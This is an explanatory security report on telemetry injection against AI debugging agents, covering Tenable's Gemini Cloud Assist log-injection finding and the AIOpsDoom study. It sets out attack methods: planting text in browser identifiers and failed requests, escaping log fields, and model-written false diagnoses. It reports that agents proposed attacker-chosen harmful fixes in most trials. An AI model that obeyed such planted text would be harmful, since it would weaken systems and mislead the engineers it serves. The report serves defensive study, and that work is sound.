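# Lateral movement through AI debugging agents that read infrastructure logs

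## What debugging agents read and how an intruder moves between systems

A debugging agent is a language model that uses tools to read the records a running computer system keeps about itself and work out why something has failed. Vendors sell these agents as SRE agents (after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running) or as AIOps (AI for IT operations). Some companies build their own, and programmers also connect ordinary coding agents to the same records. Until recently, engineers did this work by hand. An agent can read far more records than a person can, and many agents can also restart a server, change a setting or draft a code change. This creates a security problem because strangers write part of what the agent reads, and the agent has access that they lack.

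### The records

Engineers call these records telemetry. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises telemetry, distinguishes logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message about an event. A metric is numeric data aggregated over a period. A trace follows a single request through the services that handle it and consists of spans, each covering one unit of work. Error reports also count as telemetry here. When code fails, the software sends a monitoring service a report containing the error message, the place in the code and the circumstances.

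The table gives one example of each from a fictional online lamp shop. The text in bold comes from the visitor's software, so an outsider can change it.

| Record | Invented example | What an outsider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 09:12:03, warning: login failed for user **mira.k**, page **/account/login**, browser **Firefox on Linux** | User name, requested address, browser identifier |
| Metric | Share of checkout requests that failed, 09:10 to 09:15: 4.2% | The number, by sending requests that fail; no free text |
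| Trace | Request for **/lamps/brass?size=large**, browser **Firefox on Linux**: web server 12 ms, stock service 40 ms, database 1,900 ms | Requested address, browser identifier |
| Error report | Cannot read **"two"** as a quantity, basket code, line 88; user **mira.k**; page **/basket/add** | The bad value, user name, requested address |

The browser identifier, or User-Agent, is a line of text that gives a browser's name and version. The text doesn't have to be true, and someone who writes requests by hand can put a paragraph there.

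These fields end up in telemetry by design. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* requires servers to record the requested path for every web request they trace, and the query string whenever there is one. It also recommends keeping the browser identifier as the client sent it. Programmers should scrub sensitive content where their tools can identify it, but that rule is meant to keep secrets out of the telemetry and doesn't address hostile text.

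It is much harder for an outsider to write a sentence into a metric than into a log. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP metrics*, a request-duration metric carries numbers and a short set of labels, and an unfamiliar request method becomes a fixed "other" label. The project warns that some optional labels come from request headers, so an attacker could flood the metric with distinct values until it is no longer useful. An outsider can also push the number up, which is sometimes enough to set off an alert.

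Of the four, error reports can hold the most data. Sentry, an error-monitoring company, warns customers that some of its software records the values of variables at the point of failure, and some records earlier log statements. When the failure happens in a visitor's browser, the browser sends the report using a public ingest key, a write-only credential that anyone can find in the website's code. An outsider who copies the key can write the entire contents of a report.

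### The working cycle and the products

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues reduce the agents' varied designs to a common cycle of activation, analysis and solution submission. An alert usually activates the agent, for instance when the shop's servers return too many "page not found" errors within a few minutes. An engineer's ticket or chat message can also activate it, and some agents run on a schedule. During analysis, the agent queries the telemetry store over several rounds, using each answer to shape the next query. Many agents, including both that the researchers tested in AIOpsLab, a simulated operations environment, can also run commands on the machines. The agent then submits a diagnosis and a fix. A person may carry out the fix, or a second agent may do so without human involvement.

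*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by independence, from a read-only assistant to a controller that continuously makes and verifies its own changes. It defines each level by the tools the agent may read with, the tools it may write with, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. That gap is a concern because write access is what an attacker would most like to use.

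AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, released its DevOps Agent for general use on 31 March 2026. The agent covers applications on AWS, on Microsoft's Azure and on companies' own premises. According to AWS, it connects to monitoring tools, code repositories and deployment pipelines, and correlates what it finds there. Any outside service integrated through an active webhook (an address to which another service sends events) can trigger the agent, according to AWS's *What's new* page for it, and an optional filter controls how much of each event the agent receives.

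Monitoring vendors sell agents built on the telemetry they already store. DQ Channels' *New Relic Autopilot Kubernetes Agent targets complex cluster incidents* reports that New Relic's Kubernetes agent, which investigates faults in clusters of machines, runs more than 90 diagnostic detectors and then writes repair code for engineers to review and execute. PagerDuty, whose service alerts on-call engineers, has introduced an agent named Paige to automate parts of the response, according to ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*. ResolveAI, a specialist company, says its more autonomous agent takes the alert, closes what it can and calls an engineer only when needed, in a launch announcement carried by Business News This Week (*ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*).

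In-house debugging agents tend to resemble coding agents. Snowflake, a data company, built one that investigates failed data pipelines, tests a repair and opens a change request in under 16 minutes on average. A person still decides whether to deploy the repair. A general-purpose coding agent can do similar work when connected to an MCP server, which lets it query or control an outside service through the Model Context Protocol. Use is spreading beyond large firms. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes reliability agents helping smaller teams find root causes and speed up patching.

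### Movement on borrowed access

Security teams call it lateral movement when an intruder moves from one system to another, usually with access the first system already has. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, describes it as techniques to "enter and control remote systems on a network". A typical intruder gets into an employee's laptop, finds a saved login for a server, and uses it. The methods in the catalogue include using stolen access tokens, hijacking sessions, logging in to cloud services with valid accounts, and exploiting the central tools that companies use to install software on many machines at once. Legitimate credentials appeal to intruders partly because their use is harder to notice.

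A debugging agent allows a variation in which the intruder never obtains the credential. The agent keeps it and uses it on the intruder's behalf. Computer scientists call a program in that position a confused deputy, a term from a "nearly true story" that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988.

The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing system. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the customers' billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

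Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to the program. The compiler could not specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its use. With capabilities, users could only give the compiler files that they could already write to. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that AI agents will increase the number of deputies of this kind and recommends the same remedy.

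The comparison fits debugging agents well, but their position is worse. The user who caused the trouble in Hardy's example had run the compiler, whereas the person who writes into the lamp shop's logs hasn't asked the agent for anything. The request came from an engineer, whose authority is real and often extensive. Even if the agent were strictly limited to the engineer's permissions, a stranger's text could still influence how it used them.

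### From forged entries to persuasive ones

Forging log entries is an old trick. On one university's Unix machine, a student who wanted revenge on a classmate ran a script that printed fake messages on the operators' console. The messages showed the classmate repeatedly failing to gain administrator access. When one finally showed the classmate succeeding, the operators panicked and cut the power.

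The standard software version of the trick is log injection, or log forging. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, defines it as building a log message from outside input without neutralising special characters. The weakness was added to the list in 2006 from a taxonomy of security errors published the year before. Suppose a form expects a number and the application logs any input it can't read as one. A visitor submits a word, a line break, and then text laid out like a genuine log entry. The file now holds two entries, the second for an event that never happened. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, points out that an attacker can use a crafted user name to make failed logins look successful. Intruders can use such forgeries to hide their activity or incriminate somebody else, and some inject code to exploit a flaw in the program that processes the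 log. Programmers usually prevent log injection by removing or encoding line breaks, so that each event stays a single entry.

Indirect prompt injection does not need such a flaw. An attacker places text in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a database, and words it so that the model acts on it. This works because the model receives both the engineer's request and the retrieved material as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from quoted material. Pasquini and colleagues use the term "telemetry injection" for attacks through logs, metrics and traces, in which the attacker makes ordinary requests that cause a system to record chosen text. Unlike log injection, which abuses the log's format, telemetry injection relies on what a well-formed entry means to its reader. For example, a browser identifier containing a false explanation of an outage is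 still valid, so strict formatting lets it through.

The two are not fully distinct, since the fake messages in the university forgery also worked by convincing a reader who had the power to act. Now that reader may be a model with tools.

Telemetry is in one respect harder to attack than a web page. An attacker who plants text in a page usually controls the whole page, but in a log controls only a few fields of a record that someone else's software writes. The attacker has to find a request that triggers a record and copies the text into it. Failed requests are the most likely to work, because well-built applications record the input that caused an error. Pasquini and colleagues assume only that the attacker can visit the public website, whereas earlier research on poisoned telemetry, which concerned automated network defences, assumed an attacker who had already partly compromised the system.

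### Four links

An attack of this sort is a chain, and it fails if any link fails.

The write path is the route by which an outsider's text gets into telemetry, such as a login form, a web address, a browser identifier or a public ingest key. The agent then has to read the text, which means that a query has to return the planted record and the model has to take it as guidance rather than recognise it as planted. Authority is what the agent's identities, tokens and tools permit it to do. Reach is the set of systems that can be affected through that authority, directly or in several steps. Narrow authority can still give enormous reach, for example when an agent can edit only one deployment script but that script installs software on every server the company owns.

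The lamp shop example illustrates all four. An attacker with no account requests pages that do not exist, several hundred times. In each request, the attacker sets the browser identifier to text that reads like an engineer's note, blaming the missing pages on a network rule around the payments system and recommending that the rule be relaxed. The shop's web server logs every failed request with its identifier. This completes the write path, and so far the attacker has only requested web pages.

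The burst of errors triggers an alert, which starts the agent. The agent queries the past hour's errors and retrieves the planted entries. These offer a cause and a fix, which is what the agent is looking for, and the model adopts both.

The shop's engineers had given the agent permission to read telemetry and restart web servers. Last spring, after a fault at the checkout, they also let it edit network rules in the separate account that runs payments. When the agent relaxes the rule, anyone on the internet can reach an administration page that was previously open only to staff, and the attacker can try to get in. The page's other protections determine whether the attacker succeeds and how far they get, which might include customer records or the bank connection.

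Small changes at any point would have altered the result. If the agent had received only counts of errors by page, it would never have seen the note. If the engineers had withdrawn the payments permission after the checkout fault, the agent could have recommended the change but not made it, and the intruder would have had to fool an engineer as well. A test that gives hostile text to a model therefore measures only one step of the attack, which is whether the model obeys the text. A high rate of obedience does not show that an outsider could have delivered the text, or that the agent could have done much damage by obeying it.

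### Three outcomes

Reports of attacks on debugging agents often run together results that differ a great deal in seriousness.

The mildest outcome is a wrong diagnosis. The agent tells the lamp shop's engineers that a network rule caused the errors, and they waste an afternoon. This can happen without an attacker. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes models as superhuman at observing logs and traces but still prone to confusing correlation with causation. A planted diagnosis is worse than an accidental one because the attacker chooses the recommended fix, and a busy engineer may apply it.

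A more serious case is a harmful action on the same system. The agent follows the planted text and replaces the shop's database software with an old version that has a known vulnerability. The attacker may then break into the shop, which security teams would call initial access. This is a serious compromise, but so far the damage is limited to the system the attacker was already sending requests to.

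When the agent opens the payments account, the attack crosses into a different system. The attacker started with the ability to send requests to a shop and ended up affecting a system that a separate permission protected. Only this outcome is lateral movement in the strict sense. The agent served as the foothold that lateral movement requires, because while it followed the planted text, the attacker was directing a system that already had access to the next one.

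Some results are borderline cases of lateral movement. If planted text induces an agent to send out a password for the payments system, the intruder has the means to move into that system but has not yet done so. The telemetry store usually runs on separate machines from the shop, so an outsider's text enters another system whenever the shop logs it. This transfer is a normal part of logging rather than lateral movement, because it gives the outsider no control over anything until a reader acts on the text.

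## Google Gemini Cloud Assist: instructions hidden in a request header

Gemini Cloud Assist, the AI assistant built into Google Cloud, can explain log entries to the engineers who run systems there. In late 2024, Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, found that an attacker who had no account with the victim could put instructions into those entries and that the assistant would follow them.

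Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a bounty in February, and told Tenable on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. On 19 March, Tenable published advisory TRA-2025-10, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, and rated the risk as medium. A conference talk followed in July. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), published on 30 September, gives the fullest account and also covers two flaws in other Gemini products.

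### From a web request to the log

Tenable's researchers set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs whenever a request reaches its web address. They sent the function a request with instructions in the browser identifier. Google's logging service stored the identifier with the rest of the request.

A victim doesn't have to switch anything on for this to happen. On Cloud Run, a related service for running customers' programs, Google logs requests automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Logging and viewing logs in Cloud Run*. In its reference for audit logs, which record who did what in an account, Google Cloud warns that the caller's identifier "is not authenticated and should be treated accordingly". A programmer can act on that warning, but a model that receives the entry as text doesn't get it unless someone adds it.

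Tenable lists ten Google services through which an attacker could plant text this way. Four run customers' programs (Cloud Functions, Cloud Run, App Engine and Compute Engine), and three manage incoming traffic (Cloud Endpoints, API Gateway and Load Balancing). The others are the messaging service Pub/Sub, Cloud Storage, and the Vertex AI endpoints that serve models. The published demonstration covers only Cloud Functions.

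Tenable says the service has to be public "network-wise, not necessarily IAM-wise". IAM, or identity and access management, controls which accounts can use which resources. A service can therefore refuse an unauthorized request and still log it. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Cloud Run issues* supports this, since it includes advice for cases where a request refused for lack of permission has left a log entry. Requests that fail certain network restrictions leave no entry in the request log. Requiring a login therefore doesn't stop an attacker from writing to the log. Keeping the service off the public internet can, but an online shop has to stay public for its customers to reach it.

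Tenable pointed out that because the sender needs no account, an attacker could "spray" the same text at every public service on Google Cloud instead of choosing a target. Most of it would probably go unread, but the attacker would only need a few engineers to ask the assistant about a log entry containing the text.

### What the engineer clicked and saw

Tenable then acted as an engineer at the victim company. The engineer could trigger the attack by opening Logs Explorer, the page where engineers search their logs, and pressing the "Explain this log entry" button. An ordinary question of the kind the assistant is meant to answer could also trigger it, if the question led the assistant to search the logs. Tenable's examples include asking about the latest function run and asking why an application works for some users but not for others.

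The summary contained the attacker's message and a clickable phishing link. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* says the link led to a Google phishing page. In Tenable's video of the attack, the mock victim then loses their login details.

The planted text opened with characters that made the identifier field appear to end, so that the model would read the rest as an instruction rather than as part of the log entry. Tenable described this use of log injection against a model as a new class of attack.

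The engineer could see the link but had little chance of noticing that it came from planted text. The console showed only a shortened version of the prompt sent to the assistant, which left out the planted text. To see it, the engineer had to open a section labelled "Additional prompt details", which someone who has just asked for a summary to avoid reading a raw log entry is unlikely to do.

Tenable's test showed that the attack could work, but Tenable doesn't report how many attempts it took or how often the assistant complied. The test also didn't measure how many real engineers would have followed the link, because the mock victim's role was to click it.

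### What Tenable showed and what it inferred

Some of the more alarming descriptions of this flaw are about what Tenable thought an attacker could do next. The table separates these possibilities from the demonstration.

| Step | Evidence | What the attacker would also need |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text enters the log | Tenable did this with a test Cloud Function | A service that strangers can reach over the internet |
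| The summary displays the attacker's link | Tenable did this, and its video ends with a stolen login | An engineer who asks about the entry, follows the link and enters a password |
| The assistant looks up exposed assets or permission errors | Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" | An engineer with permission to see them, and a model that obeys |
| The results leave the company inside a link | Tenable proposed this as part of the same scenario | An engineer who clicks |
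| The assistant takes unauthorised actions or gains more access | The advisory lists this as a possible outcome, with no example | A connected tool that can make the change |

The lookup scenario relies on three Google interfaces that the assistant could call, which cover a customer's asset inventory, its monitoring data, and Google's recommendations for its setup. The attacker would plant text instructing the assistant to find every publicly exposed asset, or every permissions mistake, and put the results in a link's web address. When the engineer clicked the link, the browser would send the results to the attacker's server as part of the address. In the lamp shop's case, the attacker might learn of a forgotten copy of the customer database that anyone could open.

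The Hacker News' *Google Gemini AI Flaws* (2025) wrongly lists these three interfaces among the services through which an attacker could plant text. In Tenable's account, the attacker plants text through services such as Cloud Functions, and the assistant uses its authority to call the interfaces.

Tenable also hedged in its advisory, writing that an attacker "could potentially exploit Gemini integrations", and its steps for reproducing the flaw end with a misled user. The abstract of Liv Matan's July talk, *Read Between The Logs* (2025), likewise says that the attacker "may" exploit the integrations. Tenable's publications agree on where the demonstration stopped, but they can't confirm one another because they all come from the same research. Better support for the demonstrated part comes from Google, which confirmed the finding, paid for it and changed the product.

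The asset lookup may not have worked from the summary button. Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance* says that pressing the button sends the assistant only the text of the selected log entry, and that the answer draws on no other entries or resources. If the button already worked that way when Tenable tested it, planted text could have produced a phishing link but not a list of assets. To get that list, the attacker would have had to wait for an engineer to ask a question in the chat.

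The result would also have depended on the user's permissions. According to Google Cloud, the assistant has the same permissions as the person using it, and that person needs a particular role to ask about assets. An employee without the role would have had nothing to leak by this route, while an administrator might have exposed the whole inventory. Both documents describe the product as of 2026, so they are only indirect evidence about the version Tenable tested. If they do apply, the scenario is a clear case of a confused deputy.

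An attacker still has to use the stolen login or the list of weaknesses to move further, so neither is lateral movement in the strict sense. The stolen login is more serious because its owner may be able to change far more than the assistant could.

### Google's fix

Google stopped rendering hyperlinks in log summaries. An address can still appear, but as plain text that the engineer can't click, next to the words that would previously have hidden it. Tenable had noticed that Google already restricted links and images in Gemini's answers, sometimes by redirecting a link through a Google address, but those restrictions apparently didn't cover log summaries.

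The change leaves most of the attack chain in place. Strangers can still write to the log, the assistant still reads what they write, and its permissions are the same as before. The change makes the assistant's answer less likely to lead an engineer to the attacker's website, but an engineer can still copy an address into a browser. A summary can also do harm without including an address, as the false diagnosis at the lamp shop would.

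The Hacker News reports that Google also added protections against prompt injection, which might make the model less likely to follow planted text. Tenable's description of the fix mentions only the hyperlinks, so how much the other protections contribute is unclear.

The change is limited, but it has an advantage over trying to detect hostile text because a display rule still applies after the model has been fooled. A detector has to recognise each new wording. Google makes much the same argument about its general Gemini app in *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. Because "no detector catches every injection attempt", the company also uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict the addresses that Gemini can open or send information to.

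### A summary is also an output

In Tenable's demonstration, the harm came through the assistant's answer. The assistant didn't change any settings, and it may not have looked up anything beyond the log entry. Read-only access limits what an assistant can do by itself, but the person who reads its answer while investigating a fault in a cloud system often has the access needed to fix it.

The link also gained some credibility from appearing in the assistant's summary, inside Google's own console, in reply to a question the engineer had asked. An emailed link would have had to get past a spam filter and a wary reader. Tenable observed that the method needs almost no social engineering, because the victim only has to do their job. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*, Tenable advised security teams to assume that text from attackers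 will reach AI systems indirectly and to use several layers of defence against it.

Matan also examined Azure Copilot, Microsoft's comparable assistant, and did not find it vulnerable to the same attack. According to the abstract of Matan's talk, the product did not yet seem mature enough to be susceptible.

Cloud Assist has since become much more capable. Google executives Bachman and Envid announced in *Gemini Cloud Assist* (April 2026) that the tool could automate infrastructure work through Google's command-line tools and Terraform, a program that builds systems from written configurations. It could also start an investigation when an alert fired, without an engineer asking.

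Google limits these two ways of working differently. Investigations that start from alerts run under a separate agent identity. An administrator has to enable them, and by default the agent can only read telemetry and logs, Google Cloud says. Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes* add that these investigations don't change the customer's systems. Each finding cites and links to its source, such as a particular log entry, according to Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode*. An engineer who followed such citations would have found Tenable's planted text more easily.

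In the chat, the assistant can make changes with the engineer's permissions, but only after the engineer explicitly consents. This stops planted text from changing a system without anyone's knowledge. It also makes the assistant's explanation more useful to an attacker, because the engineer may rely on it when deciding whether to consent. If the engineer approves a change because of a planted diagnosis, Google Cloud's audit log will record the change under the engineer's name.

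## Operations agents misled by false explanations of errors

Tenable's planted text showed an engineer a link but did not change the diagnosis. A false diagnosis could do more damage, because many debugging agents act on their conclusions. Pasquini and colleagues at RSAC Labs and George Mason University tested an attack in which the planted text contains a false cause for an outage and a harmful fix. In 180 trials on test applications, the agents proposed the attacker's fix about 90% of the time.

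The team first posted the work in August 2025, and the USENIX Security conference published it in 2026. It covers the whole route from a stranger's web request to the agent's proposed repair and includes a defence.

### An attacker with only the public website

The attacker in the study has access only to the public website and doesn't know which model the agent runs on, which fields the application records, or whether a person approves the agent's fixes. For the attack to work, the target must use a debugging agent, have a public interface, and include something visitors send in at least one telemetry record. Almost any site with such an agent meets the last condition, since telemetry without visitors' requests would give the agent little to investigate.

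Pasquini and colleagues also assumed, realistically at the time, that the defenders had never thought about this attack. In a 2025 CyberWire interview, *Attack of the automated ops*, first author Dario Pasquini said the team had found plenty of research on these agents, but none that considered whether the agents' telemetry might be hostile.

Earlier studies of automated network defences usually assumed that the attacker already had some access. Burbano's *WIP* analysed an attacker who had partly compromised the defending agent. In 2021, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues built a simulator for defenders that learn by trial and reward, described in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, and included attackers who try to corrupt that learning. According to Pasquini and colleagues, those attackers also needed high privileges, such as malware already running on the target.

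Molina-Markham and colleagues describe their assumptions somewhat differently. Their attackers influence the defender's observations indirectly, through their own behaviour. They rejected the idea of an attacker who edits those observations directly, because someone who could tamper with logs and traffic on that scale would hardly need to fool the AI. The idea of steering a defender with misleading observations is therefore older than the 2025 study. The newer attack differs mainly in that the attacker starts outside and may get in by misleading the agent, which would only be a convenience to an intruder already inside.

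### From a failed request to a false diagnosis

The researchers automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom. The attacker first learns what is visible from outside, such as the site's server software and often its version. A crawler then browses the site and records the pages, forms and other interfaces that accept input.

The attacker can't tell which fields will end up in the log, so the tool puts the planted text into as many as it can, including form fields, cookies, web addresses and browser identifiers. It often does this in ways that make the request fail, and it also requests pages that don't exist. Software testers use the same technique, called fuzzing, to find bugs. One log entry the tool produced recorded a visitor's attempt to follow a nonexistent member of a social network, with the planted text in place of the member's name.

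Across three test applications, Pasquini and colleagues report that 100 requests planted an average of about 75 records on the social network, 22 on a hotel booking site and fewer than 6 on an online shop. One social network run that they describe in detail planted only 29 records with 120 requests. Even the lowest rate may be enough, because requests take the attacker almost no effort and the agent may need to read only one record.

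The failed requests also start the agent. In the main trials, an alert went off when an application returned more than 100 errors within a minute, and the tool's own requests were enough to trigger it. An attacker can also plant the text and wait for an agent that runs on a schedule. If the agent responds to support tickets, an attacker who can file one can choose when it investigates and what it investigates.

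The planted text gives a false cause for the errors the agent will be investigating, then a fix that would make sense if the cause were real. In one trial, the text blamed the missing pages on a web server that was too old for the site's encryption settings and recommended an upgrade from a software source that the attacker would control. Details from the first stage help the attacker name the right server software, which makes the advice more convincing.

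Writing such explanations takes little skill because a language model can do it. Pasquini and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the results of a scan, the alert the attacker expected to trigger, and the fix the attacker wanted. In one example, the alert was about failed logins and the desired fix was to open a network port. The model wrote ten false explanations, one for each service the scan had found. Their tool then adds a short label that presents the explanation as a solution or as a hint from a person. They found these labels particularly effective against more capable models.

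In one attack on the social network, the agent, running on GPT-4o, first checked measurements of network errors, dropped data and memory use. At its fifth step it fetched the web server's logs, which contained the planted text, then looked at the traces. It reported that the server was out of date and recommended the upgrade from the attacker's source. The log entry should have looked odd, since it had technical advice where a user name belonged.

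The agent also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker's text had not mentioned, and included it in its report. A human reviewer who checked the version number would find it correct, and Pasquini and colleagues worry that such details would help a false diagnosis get past review.

### A false clue instead of an order

In this attack, the agent keeps looking for the cause of the errors, as the engineer wanted, and the attacker supplies a false explanation. In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker instructs the model to drop its task and do something else.

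Pasquini and colleagues call the method adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking is an older term for an AI system collecting its reward without doing the job its designers intended. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dust it picks up, so it drops the dust and picks it up again. In adversarial reward-hacking, an attacker creates the shortcut and leaves it where the agent will look, instead of the system finding one by itself.

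The name may imply more than is known about why the agents went wrong. In the trials, they accepted the planted answer, but the results don't show whether they did so because it was an easy way to finish the task or because it seemed like good evidence. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, used the plainer term "input integrity attack", which fits either explanation.

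According to Pasquini, the team tried standard injection phrases first and had almost no success. The researchers later made a formal comparison, using ten such phrases from public sources. They attached each phrase to a harmful fix and ran it three times against the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, with the model's external safeguards switched off. None of the attempts worked. The agent flagged the text as malicious in 53.6% of the runs, and in one case it proposed limiting requests from suspicious addresses. It ignored the text in 42.9% and ran out of steps in 3.6%. (These percentages fit 28 runs, although ten phrases tried three times should give 30.)

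The comparison puts ordinary injection at some disadvantage, because several of the phrases were written for chatbots and ask for help with a novel or a role-playing game, which would look absurd in a server log. A command written in the style of an operations team might have worked better. Still, the agent often recognised these crude attacks but accepted the false explanations, even though the same tool delivered both to the same application.

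### The 180 trials

The researchers used AIOpsLab, Microsoft's simulated operations environment. It has three applications: SocialNet, a social network of more than twenty cooperating services; AstronomyShop, an online shop with more than a dozen services; and HotelReservation, a booking site. The researchers tested two types of agent on each application. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Flash adds workflow supervision and can draw on past failures. Both had up to 35 steps to submit a solution.

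Each agent ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, in versions that OpenAI released in August 2024 and April 2025. The attacker wanted one of three fixes:

- adding a hostile software source to the system
- replacing a service with an older version that has a known vulnerability
- weakening a security setting, for example by moving health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections

Together these choices give 36 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times, on freshly rebuilt machines.

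A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the fix the agent submitted matched the one the attacker intended. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether they matched. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. That is a small sample, and a judge that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of getting all 20 right. But comparing two fixes is fairly easy, and a few wrong verdicts would not change the overall result.

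An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the fix, so the success rate combines agents that would have carried it out themselves with agents that would have passed it to an engineer, who might have refused.

The test applications also had no faults of their own. The correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending junk requests, so the agent had no evidence of a genuine breakdown to weigh against the planted text. In a real outage, the agent would find other clues, and the false explanation might be less persuasive. An attacker can avoid that problem by attacking when nothing else is wrong, as in the trials.

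### Results by application and model

The table uses the detailed results in the longer version by Pasquini and colleagues, which add up to 162 successes out of 180, or 90%. Other published figures differ slightly. The failure counts in the conference version imply 160 successes, and Koetzle and Pasquini give the average as 89.2% in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*.

| Application | Successes with GPT-4o | Successes with GPT-4.1 |
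|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| AstronomyShop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| HotelReservation | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The attack's success depended most on the application. In HotelReservation, the attacker could write only into traces, and the only visitor input these recorded was the requested web address. Web addresses can't contain spaces and some other characters, so the software replaced them with codes. This made the planted sentence hard to read, and the agents often ignored it. AstronomyShop produces a large volume of telemetry that outsiders can't influence, and in most of the failed attacks there, the planted text never reached the agent. Agents recognised that they were under attack in only a handful of the 180 trials.

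Pasquini and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that "smarter" models are safer. The attack worked in 86 of 90 trials with GPT-4o and 76 of 90 with GPT-4.1, but seven of GPT-4.1's ten extra failures came from HotelReservation, where the text arrived garbled. On the other two applications, the results were similar, with 58 successes out of 60 for GPT-4o and 55 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may have been more likely to reject a garbled message but not much more likely to reject a false one. Five runs per combination are too few to tell.

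The attack succeeded at similar rates against ReAct (91%) and Flash (89%) agents. Downgrading a service was the most successful harmful fix, at 93%, compared with 88% for each of the others. The researchers think this is probably because going back to an earlier version is a normal response to an incident, so the advice looks sensible.

The attack also worked with other ways of starting the agent. The researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted best, on a schedule with no alert. It proposed the attacker's fix in 11 of 15 runs. When an alert about failed logins started the same agent on SocialNet, it proposed the attacker's fix in all 10 runs.

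These rates come from research agents running two models from 2024 and 2025, and they may not hold for the products companies use now. A commenter on Schneier's post wanted to see the attack tried on commercial platforms, which generally normalise telemetry before using it. The request is fair, but normalising mostly makes record formats consistent, and a false sentence in a valid field can survive that.

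### How far the attacker got

All three harmful fixes weaken the application that the attacker could already send requests to. A hostile software source is the most dangerous, because the attacker's code runs on the server once the server installs something from it. An outdated service contains a known vulnerability that the attacker would still have to exploit. Unencrypted health checks help only someone who can intercept the traffic.

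The study measured whether agents would propose these changes but did not measure break-ins. An intruder would still have to enter the weakened application and find a way from there into another system. The results are therefore strong evidence about how an outsider could prepare for initial access, but only indirect evidence about lateral movement.

The agent's permissions could shorten that route. Pasquini told CyberWire that such agents have administrator-level privileges and can install software or change how a network routes its traffic. If an agent has that kind of access to several systems, an attacker could use a false explanation to recommend a change to a system the attacker can't reach, as happened with the lamp shop's payments account. None of the trials tested this.

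### Why detectors missed the text

Some companies use a second program, trained to recognise prompt injection, to screen what a model reads. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of these detectors line by line on the telemetry and other system output that the agents received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the planted explanations, while DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on harmless text. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) likewise found that cloud providers' detectors largely missed text planted in logs.

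Koetzle and Pasquini say the attack is too different from the ones the detectors were trained on, not that the detectors are broken. The longer version by Pasquini and colleagues gives two reasons for this mismatch. Detectors learn mostly from ordinary prose, so a sentence inside a log entry is unfamiliar. They also look for attempts to replace the model's task, which these explanations never make.

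More training on logs could help with the first problem. The second is harder, because the planted text is mainly a claim about why a server failed, and genuine logs are full of such claims. To reject the false one, a detector would need the real cause of the failure, which is what the agent was supposed to find. It might do better to flag technical advice that appears in a user name, where it doesn't belong. This check relies on where the text came from, as does the researchers' own defence.

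### Removing visitors' text before the agent reads it

The defence, AIOpsShield, sits between the telemetry and the agent. It removes all text it has identified as writable by visitors, without judging whether that text is hostile. This method is called telemetry sanitisation.

Before the agent goes into service, the defenders run the attack tool against their own application with a harmless marker string in place of the false explanation. They then search all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including copies the software has re-encoded, to find the places where an outsider could write text.

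AIOpsShield turns each of these records into a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. For loosely formatted log entries, a language model writes a matching pattern and names each variable part, such as "timestamp" or "username". The model works from five versions of the entry, each with a different random string in place of the marker, so the pattern doesn't depend on what the marker looked like. If the pattern fails to match the examples, the software reports the error and the model tries again. For traces and other strictly formatted records, a conventional program can derive the structure without a model.

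When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the visitor's text with labels. A failed login to the lamp shop by mira.k, from Firefox on Linux, might reach the agent as a failed login by User 12 from Browser 7. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in forty times or that every failure came from the same browser. Engineers can still read the original records.

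The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

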